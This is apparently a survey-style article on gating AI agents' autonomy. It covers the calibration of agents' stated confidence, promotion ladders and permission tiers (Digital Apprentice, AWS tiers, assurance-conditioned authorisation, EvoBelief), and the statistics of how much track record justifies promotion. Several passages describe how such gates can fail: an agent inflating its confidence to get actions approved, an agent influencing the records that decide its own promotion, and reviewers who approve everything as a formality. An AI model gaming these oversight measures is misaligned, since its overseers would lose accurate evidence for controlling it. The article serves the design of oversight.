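A correction fitted to one kind of task may also leave the agent badly overconfident on another. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 agents were overconfident on all five benchmarks tested, but their calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark and how the agents were asked. Replacing the model can also make a correction fail. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a frontier model succeeded on 72% of the questions and a model with 32 billion parameters on 66% of the same questions, but the frontier model's calibration error was twice as large.

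### When decisions do not follow beliefs

An agent can state a reasonable probability and still make a poor decision. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, distinguishes calibrated belief from calibrated action, which means acting when the evidence justifies it and declining otherwise.

Aggarwal asked 12 models, acting as analysts, whether a share would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could give a client a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could know. Aggarwal counted any answer with a probability as a commitment and treated declining as correct.

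The models committed in 6.5% of cases when they had no market data, 14.8% when they had two past prices, and 54.0% when they had a full panel of technical indicators, such as moving averages and measures of volatility. Their stated probabilities changed little, with the average distance from 50% growing from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

To test whether the models were responding to the panel's information or its appearance, Aggarwal scrambled the panel by replacing six indicators with values for the same asset from an earlier date, so nothing looked wrong. Across 24 events, the models committed in 24.5% of cases with a sparse panel, 37.6% with the full genuine panel and 38.3% with the scrambled one. When Aggarwal also replaced the prices and the description of the market, they committed in 36.8% of cases. Scrambled data thus encouraged commitment about as much as genuine data did. A panel that visibly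 belonged to a different asset did not have this effect.

The models varied widely around these averages. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4% of the time with the sparse panel, 63% with the genuine one and 71% with the scrambled one. Four models never committed, though one of them mostly gave unreadable answers, and three committed nearly every time, whichever panel they saw.

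In the answers given with the full panel, the models' stated chance of a rise averaged 49.1%, close to the 50.6% of cases in which prices rose. But prices rose only 35% of the time when the models put the chance at 55–65%, and 67% of the time when they put it at 35–45%. An audit that compared only averages would miss this reversal. It may be specific to the period tested, because the models usually agreed with one another and followed recent trends.

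A more careful audit would therefore detect the bad forecasts but still miss the change in behaviour, because the panel mainly affected whether the models answered at all. Testing them only on questions with knowable answers would also miss this change, because the same models were right 99.9% of the time when the panel contained the answer.

This failure supports putting the decision outside the agent. With the full panel, the models committed in 54% of cases but had at least 65% confidence in a rise or a fall in only 7.5%, so a gate requiring that much confidence would have blocked most of their answers. Aggarwal also asked six models to estimate how much of an advantage they had. The best cut-off on those estimates separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 84% accuracy, compared with 68% for the models' own decisions.

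Agents can be prompted or trained to restrain themselves, but this is less dependable than restraining them from outside. Telling the models to consider first whether the question was answerable reduced commitment from 54% to 10%. Aggarwal also trained a small model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers, and it then never committed on the original share questions. But in one run where the required format left no room for reasoning, a variant trained on slightly fewer cases committed on all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

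*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found a closer link between models' estimates of their chances of success and their decisions about whether to take on a task. The decisions were roughly rational given the estimates, and went wrong because the estimates were too high. Failure carried a penalty in those tests, whereas Aggarwal's prompt mentioned no penalty for answering, which may explain the difference. After failing, some of the models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

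### Training agents on their outcomes

Training can improve the estimates themselves. Hathidara rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for each statement of confidence it made during simulated household tasks, according to how the whole attempt ended. If c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward is

1 − (c − Y)²

When an attempt fails, an agent that stated 80% confidence in success receives a reward of 0.36, while one that stated 20% receives 0.96. Like the Brier score, this reward favours honest estimates. The training also rewarded success at the task. Four variants added terms to control the spread of the confidence values, and two of these variants gave successes and failures equal weight.

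The exact formula for the confidence reward seems to matter little. On recorded online-shopping tasks, six different formulas produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 when training rewarded only task performance.

In the household simulation, average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the low base rate of success. The calibration error fell with it, from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, with no measurable loss of task success. The ranking of steps also improved, as the share of steps belonging to successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence.

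At the first step, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, because the model had learned to recognise which tasks it tended to fail. It still could not tell which attempts at the same task would succeed. In a second simulation, TextWorld, training improved this ability over the first three steps, but not over the full attempt. Such training could help a gate reject unsuitable tasks, but it helps less in spotting a bad attempt at a task the agent can sometimes do. Hathidara tested only models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

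### Can a gate use stated confidence?

Some frontier models judge their chances well on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. A quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. A model can do well on these by recognising that it is guessing, which is easier than predicting whether a long task will succeed.

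There is also good evidence that agents' confidence predicts success on longer tasks, but only at the end of the task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research difficult questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. At the final step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested averaged above 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their earlier confidence referred to work that no longer mattered. On one benchmark, 87% of attempts included such a change, and the average was 8.5 per attempt.

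The final estimates in that study were far more informative than those in the programming study, possibly because a research agent can compare its answer with each condition in the question, while the code reviewers could not see the test results. If so, an agent's confidence is a better basis for a gate when the agent can check its work.

If a research agent delivers only a final answer, a gate can hold that answer back when confidence is low. But an agent that trades or sends messages as it works will already have done any harm by the time a reliable estimate is available.

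A gate should therefore not treat an agent's stated confidence as its actual chance of success. It can use an adjusted version if the same model's results on similar tasks show that it succeeds more often when it is more confident, and if the agent has not learned to inflate its numbers to get its actions approved. The evidence here gives little reason to expect that pattern in trading. Without it, the agent's confidence adds no information beyond its overall success rate, and a gate has to rely on the track record alone.

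## How do gates based on a track record work?

A gate based on past results needs a way to score them, a period over which to score them and a minimum score the agent must reach. It does not need the agent's own estimate of its chances of success. Physicists built a simple model of a financial market that includes all three parts of such a gate.

*From market games to real-world markets* (Jefferies, Hart and colleagues, 2000) extends the minority game by letting agents stay out of trading until their past predictions are good enough. In the basic game, an odd number of agents must each buy or sell in every round, and the less popular side wins. Being in the minority is profitable because a crowd of buyers drives up the price that each of them pays.

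### A threshold on past predictions

Each agent holds a few fixed strategies. A strategy gives a prediction for every possible pattern of recent price movements. With a memory of two rounds there are four patterns (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), so a strategy is a list of four predictions. After each round, every strategy gains a point if its prediction was correct and loses a point if it was wrong. Only the last T rounds count toward the score. The agent follows its best-scoring strategy, but it trades only if that strategy's score exceeds a threshold, r_min.

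Jefferies and colleagues simulated 101 agents with two strategies each, a memory of two rounds and a window of 50. At low thresholds, nearly all the agents traded. At high ones, almost none did. A rough formula for the average number of traders treats each score as the result of T coin tosses. An agent stays out only if all of its s strategies fall short, so with N agents

traders ≈ N × (1 − P[score < r_min]^s)

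For the simulated population, the formula gives these figures:

| Threshold r_min | Correct predictions needed in 50 rounds | Expected traders out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 18 | 101 |
| −5 | 23 | 95 |
| 5 | 28 | 43 |
| 15 | 33 | 3 |

In this calculation, 43 agents pass a standard of 56% correct even though none of the strategies has any skill. Each agent has two strategies and needs only one to pass, which improves its chances. Scores in the simulated game do not behave quite like coin tosses, because many agents share the same best strategy. These agents crowd onto the same side and lose, which pulls high scores back towards zero.

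Strategies gain and lose points whether or not the agent trades on them. An agent that isn't trading therefore keeps learning which of its strategies work, and it trades again when one passes the threshold. Jefferies and colleagues also applied the threshold to the agent's own record of correct predictions, and the number of traders fell in a similar way. But a round without a trade adds zero to that record, so an agent that needed a score above zero to trade could never start.

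A later version of the model combines the two records. The threshold for an agent's strategies rises when the agent's own results are poor:

r_min = max[0, −(r − λσ)]

Here r is the agent's personal score, σ is the standard deviation of its success and λ is its aversion to risk. If λσ is 4, an agent with a personal score of 10 has a threshold of zero, and one with a score of −6 has a threshold of 10. The record also determines how much the agent trades. It stakes a share of its wealth equal to the best strategy's score minus the threshold, divided by the window T. If the best strategy's score is 20, the threshold is 10 and T is 50, the agent stakes 20%.

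At intermediate thresholds, the market sometimes nearly emptied and then filled with traders all at once, causing large price swings. Real gates that share a rule and data might also open together. But the model's agents apply the threshold to themselves, so it is not strictly a gate. When Jefferies and colleagues fed the model real price data, the population as a whole predicted better than chance, but this does not show how much the threshold contributed.

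### Promotion one skill at a time

Modern designs replace the single threshold with increasing levels of permission. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice gives an agent a separate level for each skill, so it might send routine letters on its own while a person still checks its contracts.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work and form hypotheses, without producing anything | Guides the agent's conclusions |
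| Sandbox | Write isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| Draft | Produce work intended for use | Approves each piece before it takes effect |
| Autonomous | Carry out the skill alone | Steps in for exceptions |

A person can move the agent from observation to the sandbox after a set number of sessions. Every later promotion depends on a correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct. The windows do not overlap. The rule for promotion is

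promote ⇔ (C1 and C2) and (no scorer or Q1) and H = 1

C1 requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, and C2 requires it to be no higher than a fixed limit. Q1 applies only if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, and it requires a set share of outputs to reach an acceptable quality score. H = 1 means that a person has authorised the promotion and the system has recorded it.

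Suppose an agent drafts letters, there is no automatic scorer, and the limit is a 5% correction rate per window of 50 letters. If a supervisor corrects 12, 8, 5 and then 2 letters in four successive windows, the rate falls from 24% to 4%. The agent then meets C1 and C2, and the supervisor may promote it.

C1 can block agents that already perform well because it requires improvement. An agent that needs one correction in every window has a steady correction rate of 2%, well below the limit, but it never qualifies because it never improves. An agent that needs no corrections cannot improve on zero, so it would have to get worse before it could be promoted. In practice, random variation would eventually let the 2% agent qualify, even though it had not really improved. Waiving C1 for agents that stay far below the limit would solve the problem.

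The system automatically moves a skill down a level when its correction rate exceeds a second limit, or when a measure of uncertainty indicates that requests now differ too much from those the agent knows. To regain the level, the agent must meet the full promotion rule again, with a new authorisation. Using a rate instead of reacting to each error keeps ordinary mistakes from moving the skill up and down repeatedly.

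Weber and Taneja distinguish three possible causes of a rise in corrections: a decline in the agent's work, a change in the supervisor's methods, and a change in the scoring criteria. If the agent's work has declined, the system should restore an earlier version and increase review. If the supervisor now works differently, the agent needs new examples. If the criteria have changed, the organisation should rescore the old record using the new criteria.

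The correction rate is also harder to interpret at the autonomous level. A person sees every draft in the sandbox, but once the agent works alone, the rate may reflect only the errors that someone happens to notice. The gate therefore has to rely more on automatic scoring and checks for unfamiliar requests.

A gate should take account of corrections as well as approvals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends a separate record for each class of action, and distinguishes the share of proposals that reviewers approve from the share they approve without changes. If a programmer fixes the same serious error in every proposal before accepting it, the approval rate is 100%, but the agent would repeat the error each time if it worked alone. Even unmodified approvals can mislead, because they may reflect careless reviewing. If they become more common while the team also has to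 undo more of the agent's changes, the agent should not be promoted.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of a language model's answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a second language model as judge. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had organised a professional's material into examples of method and style. When requests moved to a new topic, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot shows that such a system can detect and reverse a fall in a judge's scores, but it included no significance tests. It also did not test promotion, so it leaves open whether the promotion rule selects the right agents.

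### One score for the whole agent

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a design that rates the agent as a whole. It combines five measures over the agent's last 50 actions into a score from 0 to 100. Accuracy has a weight of 25%, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each. Safety here means respecting boundaries and using only permitted tools.

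| Tier | Score | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with a review of anomalies |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, with checks only afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To be promoted, it must hold a score five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It loses the tier only when its score falls to the bottom of that tier's range. This gap keeps an agent near a boundary from moving back and forth between tiers.

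A weighted average can hide a dangerous weakness. An agent that scored zero on safety and full marks on everything else would still total 80, enough for the trusted tier. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it. Operators' decisions also limit the safety score. If they reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70, which lowers its total by at least six points, to a maximum of 94. Promotion to the autonomous tier requires 96, so the agent cannot enter it, though an agent already there could stay if 70 is above the safety minimum.

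The overall score also lets an agent earn write access by reading well, which separate records for each skill would prevent. An agent on probation can only read and list information, so its first 50 actions provide no evidence of how well it writes or deletes. Human approval of high-risk actions in the next tier reduces the danger, but the agent can still make lower-risk changes based on its record of reading and listing.

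AWS enforces the tiers outside the agent, using a gateway that checks each tool call and hides tools that the current tier forbids. If one agent delegates work to another, the lower of their two tiers applies. AWS offers the weights and boundaries as a starting template and reports no results from using them.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a similar combination of slow promotion and fast restriction in a simulation. Its score is

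0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

with each quantity between 0 and 1. To move up, an agent must exceed the boundary of its current level by 0.05 in three consecutive observations. A drop of 0.10 between two observations is enough to restrict it. A fall in trust from 0.8 to 0.6 would do this if nothing else changed. The weights and thresholds are the designers' choices, not estimates from data, so the simulation shows how such a rule behaves but not which values are safe.

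Both designs promote agents slowly and demote them quickly because promoting an agent too early can cause harm, while the main loss from demoting it by mistake is usually time and useful work. This reasoning fails when the fallback would do more damage than a few more errors by the agent.

### Who judges the evidence?

A score is only as reliable as the records behind it, and an agent that keeps its own records can influence its promotion. Assurance-conditioned authorisation, Shajari's scheme for narrowing permissions as evidence lapses, addresses this by separating performance, assurance and authority. Good results can lead to permission only if they support a specific claim, such as that the agent trades safely without supervision. A policy then determines what that claim permits, within a limit the owner sets.

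The agent may ask for more authority, and its results may count as evidence, but it cannot decide whether those results are enough. The evidence should come from sources the agent does not control, such as protected logs, simulated trading records, hidden tests and human reviewers. Each item must be genuine and relevant to current conditions. If an agent has rewritten its own memory and skills since it was tested last month, the test result is still genuine but may no longer apply.

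Shajari also counts a change as a promotion if it permits even one request that the agent could not make before, and any such change must meet the promotion requirements. For example, if an owner halves a trading agent's maximum order but allows it to trade options for the first time, the change is a promotion. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* adopts the same rule. A single trust score cannot express a change that reduces authority in one respect and increases it in another, and Shajari prefers separate limits on instruments, order sizes, borrowing and delegation.

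Shajari tested part of the scheme in a prototype trading system with a simulated broker. The owner's limit was $30,000 per order, and the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market moved into conditions that the evidence did not cover, the system reduced the limit to $1,000, ended live trading and allowed the agent only to propose simulated orders. It restored the earlier permissions when normal conditions returned. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent kept trading live after the same loss of evidence, with a limit of $5,000. The agent's permissions therefore depend on the policy as well as the evidence, and the scheme does not determine which policy is right.

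In another test, the system approved an order and then reduced the agent's authority before the order went out. The gateway rejected the order because it had been approved under the agent's earlier, broader permissions. Without such a check, an agent could continue to act on old approvals for some time after its demotion. These tests show that the software follows its rules. They did not include gradual promotion from a low starting level and were not designed to show whether the rules prevent losses.

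Where a person authorises promotion, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how well that person reviews the agent's work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its official level suggests. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice serious errors by planting flawed proposals, which the system blocks from taking effect. Weber and Taneja recommend similar checks, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking.

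### Testing whether an agent understands its limits

A record of completed work may consist mostly of easy cases, so *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes adversarial tests instead. The tests are meant to show whether an agent understands the constraints on its work and respects them under pressure. The result determines which contracts the agent may accept and how much money it may risk.

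There are three tests. In the first, the agent must follow instructions while the text it works from is compressed to different degrees, and its worst result counts. Another questions the agent over five turns and ends with a fabricated claim, to see whether it accepts it. The third puts it through five turns of conflicting evidence and invented institutional pressure about an ethical dilemma. A gate converts each result into a tier, and the agent receives the lowest:

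tier = min(g₁, g₂, g₃)

An agent that reaches tiers 4, 3 and 1 on the three tests gets tier 1. Like AWS's safety minimum, this rule stops strength in one area from making up for weakness in another, but it covers every measure. It also makes the gate very sensitive to a flaw in any one test. In the ethical dialogue, for example, an agent scores zero unless it changes its position or its confidence falls by at least two points. An agent that firmly holds a correct view would therefore land in the lowest tier, whatever its other results.

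Certification also expires gradually. The gate multiplies each audit result by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the audit and λ sets the rate of decline. With λ at 0.1 per month, a result of 0.9 falls below a threshold of 0.8 after about five weeks. Random re-audits become more likely as time passes and are more frequent at higher tiers. An agent that fails one drops immediately to the tier its new results justify. Any change to an agent's weights or architecture cancels its certificate.

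Baxi argues that separate tests of this kind are needed because ordinary ability does not predict robustness. One piece of evidence is a correlation of only 0.083 between model size and robustness to false claims. But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. In another test, of seven models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 reasoned best about ethical dilemmas, yet both scored below the pass mark of 0.5 for adapting their behaviour.

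The proposal has no simulation or pilot and rests on three theorems. One is that an agent can never risk more than its tier allows, which follows directly from each tier's budget limit. Another is that agents earn more by becoming robust than by becoming more capable. This is true by construction because the profit formula has no term for how well an agent does its work.

The theorem that the economy never becomes less safe as it grows seems to be wrong. Baxi measures safety as the average robustness of all agents, weighted by the money each puts at risk. Suppose the only agent has a robustness of 0.9 and $100 at risk. If a second agent joins with a robustness of 0.6 and $50 at risk, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The proof shows that the newcomer's contribution is not negative, but the average still falls whenever an agent with below-average robustness joins.

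### Giving authority to individual rules

Gates can also apply to something smaller than an agent or a skill. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gates the individual rules that an agent learns about its surroundings. The language model does not change. Software outside it stores each rule with the evidence for it and controls when the rule may influence the agent.

A rule begins as a hypothesis of the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will happen". The system forms a hypothesis when an outcome contradicts the model's prediction, or when the answer to an open question would affect the next decision. A new hypothesis can motivate an experiment, but the agent cannot treat it as knowledge when it works on a task.

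A hypothesis gains authority only when it has enough support from separate episodes, separate objects and independent tests. For most of the environments, Wang and colleagues require confirmation with at least two objects in at least two episodes. The event that suggested the hypothesis cannot validate it by itself. At least one confirmation must also come from a situation that the hypothesis did not influence, so that its record does not come entirely from decisions it caused.

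Once a rule passes this single standard, the software can use it for both prediction and action, though the rule affects actions mostly by changing predictions. Before each decision, the language model predicts the result of every candidate action without seeing the learned rules. The software then finds validated rules whose conditions hold and whose evidence covers the objects involved, and uses them to correct the predictions. A corrected prediction can lower an action's ranking or exclude the action if a precondition is missing. The software can also chain several rules into a short plan and carry out its first step, even if the language model never proposed that step.

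For example, an agent in a simulated household had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. A version without learned rules tried to cool the mug while standing across the kitchen from the fridge. Nothing happened, and it used up its 50 decisions without recovering. While handling bread, the full system had formed a rule that the agent must be at the open fridge to cool something, and it had confirmed the rule with lettuce. The software therefore sent the agent to the fridge first, and the agent finished the task in ten decisions.

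Counterexamples reduce a rule's authority in stages. The system first narrows the rule to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the system removes the rule's authority but keeps its record, so new evidence can restore that authority. If repeated failures leave the rule with no support, the system retires it.

Unlike the promotion ladders, this kind of gate lets the agent fall back on its default behavior when no validated rule applies. The gate therefore protects the agent from acting on bad new rules, but the agent can still act on bad assumptions it already had.

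Wang and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. Compared with a matched version in which learned rules had no influence, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on 134 household tasks from 43% to 66%, and GPT-5.4's from 45% to 76%. In a grid world where the key to a door changed without warning halfway through, it succeeded in 70% of episodes on new test layouts, compared with 1%. When the old key stopped working, the system retired its rule and validated a new one. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where a rule needed only one successful prediction on a previously unseen crystal, the agent completed 10 of 12 easier tasks and 7 of 12 harder ones, while the other methods completed none.

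In the grid world, Wang and colleagues also let the system keep learning rules but prevented validated rules from controlling its actions, and success fell. Without active experiments, the most important rules never gained enough support, and the agent did no better than with its original assumptions. These results show that learned rules are useful once they can control actions. The comparison with the version without rules does not show how much the validation standard contributed, because a system that trusted every new rule immediately might also have done better than one that used none.

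Two confirmations can be enough when the same action nearly always has the same effect. They would be weak evidence for a rule about share prices, because guessing by coin toss would be right twice in a row a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues accept that unpredictable environments would need statistical tests instead of simple counts.

### The designs side by side

| Design | What it scores | Over what period | What the permission covers | Who or what promotes | What triggers demotion |
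|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold minority game | Correct minus wrong predictions | Last T rounds | All trading by the agent | Fixed rule | Score no longer above the threshold |
| Digital Apprentice | Corrections, and quality where a scorer exists | Latest window, compared with three windows earlier | One skill | A person, once the record qualifies | Too many corrections or unfamiliar requests |
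| AWS tiers | Weighted average of five measures | Last 50 actions | The whole agent | Scoring system | Low total, low safety score or a detected attack |
| Assurance-conditioned authorisation | Claims backed by genuine, relevant evidence | Set by policy | Separate actions and limits | Policy, within the owner's limit | Evidence that lapses or no longer applies |
| Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy | Worst of three test results | Latest audit, discounted by age | The whole agent | Audit | Failed re-audit or an old certificate |
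| EvoBelief | Confirmed predictions | The rule's whole record | One learned rule | Software outside the language model | Counterexamples |

Only EvoBelief has been tested on language-model agents whose success depended on what the gate let through, and all its tests were in simulated worlds. The minority game simulates much simpler traders. The evidence for assurance-conditioned authorisation covers withdrawing and restoring permissions in prototype software, and the evidence for the Digital Apprentice covers the quality of outputs. The AWS tiers and the Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy are proposals.

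A proper test of a promotion ladder would let some agents act without qualifying, under close limits, and compare their results with those of agents that had qualified. None of the work on the four ladders in the table includes such a comparison, so it is unknown whether promoted agents would do better than those held back.

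## How much evidence should open the gate?

Suppose the share-trading agent, which breaks even at 60% accuracy, has a true accuracy of 65%. The decision to promote it can rest only on its record, which depends partly on luck. The designer therefore has to decide how often to accept a false promotion, which lets in an agent that does no better than break even, and how often to accept a wrongful exclusion, which keeps out an agent that does better. A common choice is a 5% chance of promoting an agent that only breaks even and an 80% chance of promoting the competent one.

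Over n independent forecasts, the share an agent gets right varies around its true accuracy p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). If a break-even agent is to reach the pass mark c only 5% of the time, c must be 1.645 standard deviations above 60%. If the competent agent is to reach it 80% of the time, c must be 0.842 standard deviations below 65%:

c = 0.60 + 1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / n)

c = 0.65 − 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

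Both equations hold when

√n = (1.645 × 0.490 + 0.842 × 0.477) / 0.05 ≈ 24.1

This gives n ≈ 583. At one forecast per trading day, the test takes two years and four months, and the agent has to get at least 370 forecasts right, or about 63.5%.

The 0.05 in the last equation is the margin between the agent's accuracy and the standard. The number of forecasts required grows with the inverse square of this margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the length of the test.

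| True accuracy | Average gain per trade | Forecasts needed | Trading years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20% | 142 | 0.6 |
| 65% | 0.10% | 583 | 2.3 |
| 62% | 0.04% | 3,687 | 15 |
| 61% | 0.02% | 14,796 | 59 |

An agent that is right 61% of the time would earn 5% of its stake a year but would need 59 years to qualify.

Shortening the test without allowing more false promotions mostly keeps out good agents. With only 50 forecasts, an agent would need 37 correct to qualify, and the agent with 65% accuracy would pass about 12% of the time. Judging each trade separately does not help much either. The agent that is right 70% of the time on one day in four needs 142 forecasts from its good days, which take 568 trading days to collect.

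Comparing two agents takes more evidence than comparing one with a fixed standard, mainly because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, estimates that it takes about 356 trials of each system to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%.

All these figures assume independent forecasts, but forecasts for different shares often succeed or fail together because the shares respond to the same news. If m forecasts have an average correlation of r between their results, they carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, an agent that forecasts ten shares a day makes the equivalent of 2.7 independent forecasts a day, so the test takes 216 days instead of the 58 needed if all ten were independent. Overlapping forecasts cause a similar problem. If the agent predicts the price ten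 days ahead, forecasts made on consecutive days cover nine of the same days.

### Checking until the agent passes

The 5% limit also depends on the gate checking the record only once, at a time fixed in advance. If the gate also checks the running total halfway through, using the same 5% test, a break-even agent's chance of promotion rises to 8%. If it keeps checking indefinitely, the agent will eventually pass. Fresh windows, like those Weber and Taneja use in their promotion ladder, do not remove the problem, because a break-even agent with a 5% chance of passing each window is more likely than not to pass at least one of 14.

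Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every forecast. It divides the probability of the agent's record if its accuracy were 65% by the probability of the same record if its accuracy were 60%. The ratio starts at 1. Each correct forecast multiplies it by 0.65/0.60, or 1.083, and each wrong one by 0.35/0.40, or 0.875. The gate opens if the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and the agent fails if the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21.

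This test has about the same error rates as the fixed one but usually ends sooner. It takes about 360 forecasts on average for the 65% agent and 250 for a break-even agent. An agent that is right 55% of the time fails after about 100. Some tests last longer than 583 forecasts, so a designer has to plan for the longer ones. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test for robot policies that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%.

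The ratio can also be read as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the agent's forecasts. The odds are fair if the agent is right 60% of the time, which is its break-even rate, so the gambler has no advantage when betting on a break-even agent. Ville's inequality, given in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), limits the probability that such a gambler ever multiplies the starting stake by c to at most 1/c. A gate that opens only when the stake has grown twentyfold therefore promotes a break-even agent at most 5% of the time, however often it checks. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand price charts, uses a betting process of this kind because evaluators often stop early when money runs out or the result looks settled.

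A confidence sequence provides the same protection in the form of a range. After each forecast, the gate recalculates a range for the agent's accuracy, and there is a 95% chance that every range in the sequence contains the true value. The gate can open as soon as the lower end passes 60%. These ranges are wider than an ordinary confidence interval calculated once. *CELEUS* (2026) applies confidence sequences to language models and reduces the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative answers to label.

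A gate could also use a Bayesian rule. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a Bayesian estimate depends on the data and the prior assumptions, not on why the evaluator stopped testing. But this does not by itself guarantee a limit on how often a break-even agent gets through, and a gate usually needs that guarantee.

### Changing markets and changing models

A test that lasts more than two years may average over conditions that no longer apply. Suppose an agent is right 72% of the time for the first 300 days and 55% of the time for the remaining 283. It would finish with about 372 correct forecasts and pass, although it had been losing money for more than a year. A shorter window would reveal the decline sooner but provide less evidence about the agent's accuracy. Sequential tests do not avoid this tradeoff because they also assume that accuracy stays constant.

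The agent may also change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats a record as evidence only about the model version, prompts and surrounding software that produced it. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) adds tools, retrieval settings and the running environment to this list. Under its rules, a new model version needs new evidence even if the code is identical.

Such a change can happen without anyone deciding to make it. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) describes tests in which an automatic file migration replaced the model weights partway through two of the conditions being compared. Its remedy is to record which model produced each response and exclude any run in which the model changed.

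If these rules are applied strictly, many agents will never complete a 583-day test, because their developers will replace the model first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends calculating in advance whether the record can ever become large enough. If it cannot, the agent should not gain wider autonomy for the action based on that record, even if every result so far has been good.

### Testing many agents

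Twenty agents that exactly break even, each tested once at the 5% level, produce at least one false promotion with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The best record in a group is especially misleading. After 250 forecasts each, the best of these twenty agents would by luck alone have been right about 66% of the time on average.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of agents, so each is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false promotion below 5%, but an agent that is right 65% of the time then needs about 1,260 forecasts, or five years of daily forecasts, to keep its 80% chance of passing. Choosing the best agent on one set of forecasts and testing only that agent on a new set requires fewer forecasts.

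Even when no one picks out the best candidate, more than 5% of promoted agents can be incompetent, because the 5% limit applies to the share of incompetent candidates that pass. If 10 of 100 candidates are right 65% of the time and the other 90 only break even, the test promotes about eight of the first group and four or five of the second. More than a third of the promoted agents would then have no advantage.

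### Rare disasters

Average accuracy reveals little about rare, severe failures, such as an agent deleting a database. A record may contain no such failure simply because it is short. If the true failure rate is f, the probability of n clean independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

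With 95% confidence, 20 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is at most 13.9%, and 50 show that it is at most 5.8%. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to bound the failure rate at 5% with 90% confidence, compared with 59 for 95% confidence. If one trial fails, establishing the same 5% bound with 95% confidence takes 93 trials in total.

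*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this calculation to software that checks each command an agent tries to run. The software keeps a separate count of clean, human-approved runs for each type of action on each resource, and by default it lets the agent act unattended after ten. Ten clean runs cannot reliably rule out failure rates of up to 25.9%, though the chance that the eleventh run fails is probably much lower.

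The paper proposes a stricter threshold for riskier actions. A rejection resets the count to zero, so qualifying usually takes many more reviews than the threshold. The last column shows the average number of reviews for an agent whose failure rate equals the one in the first column.

| Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed in a row | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
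| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

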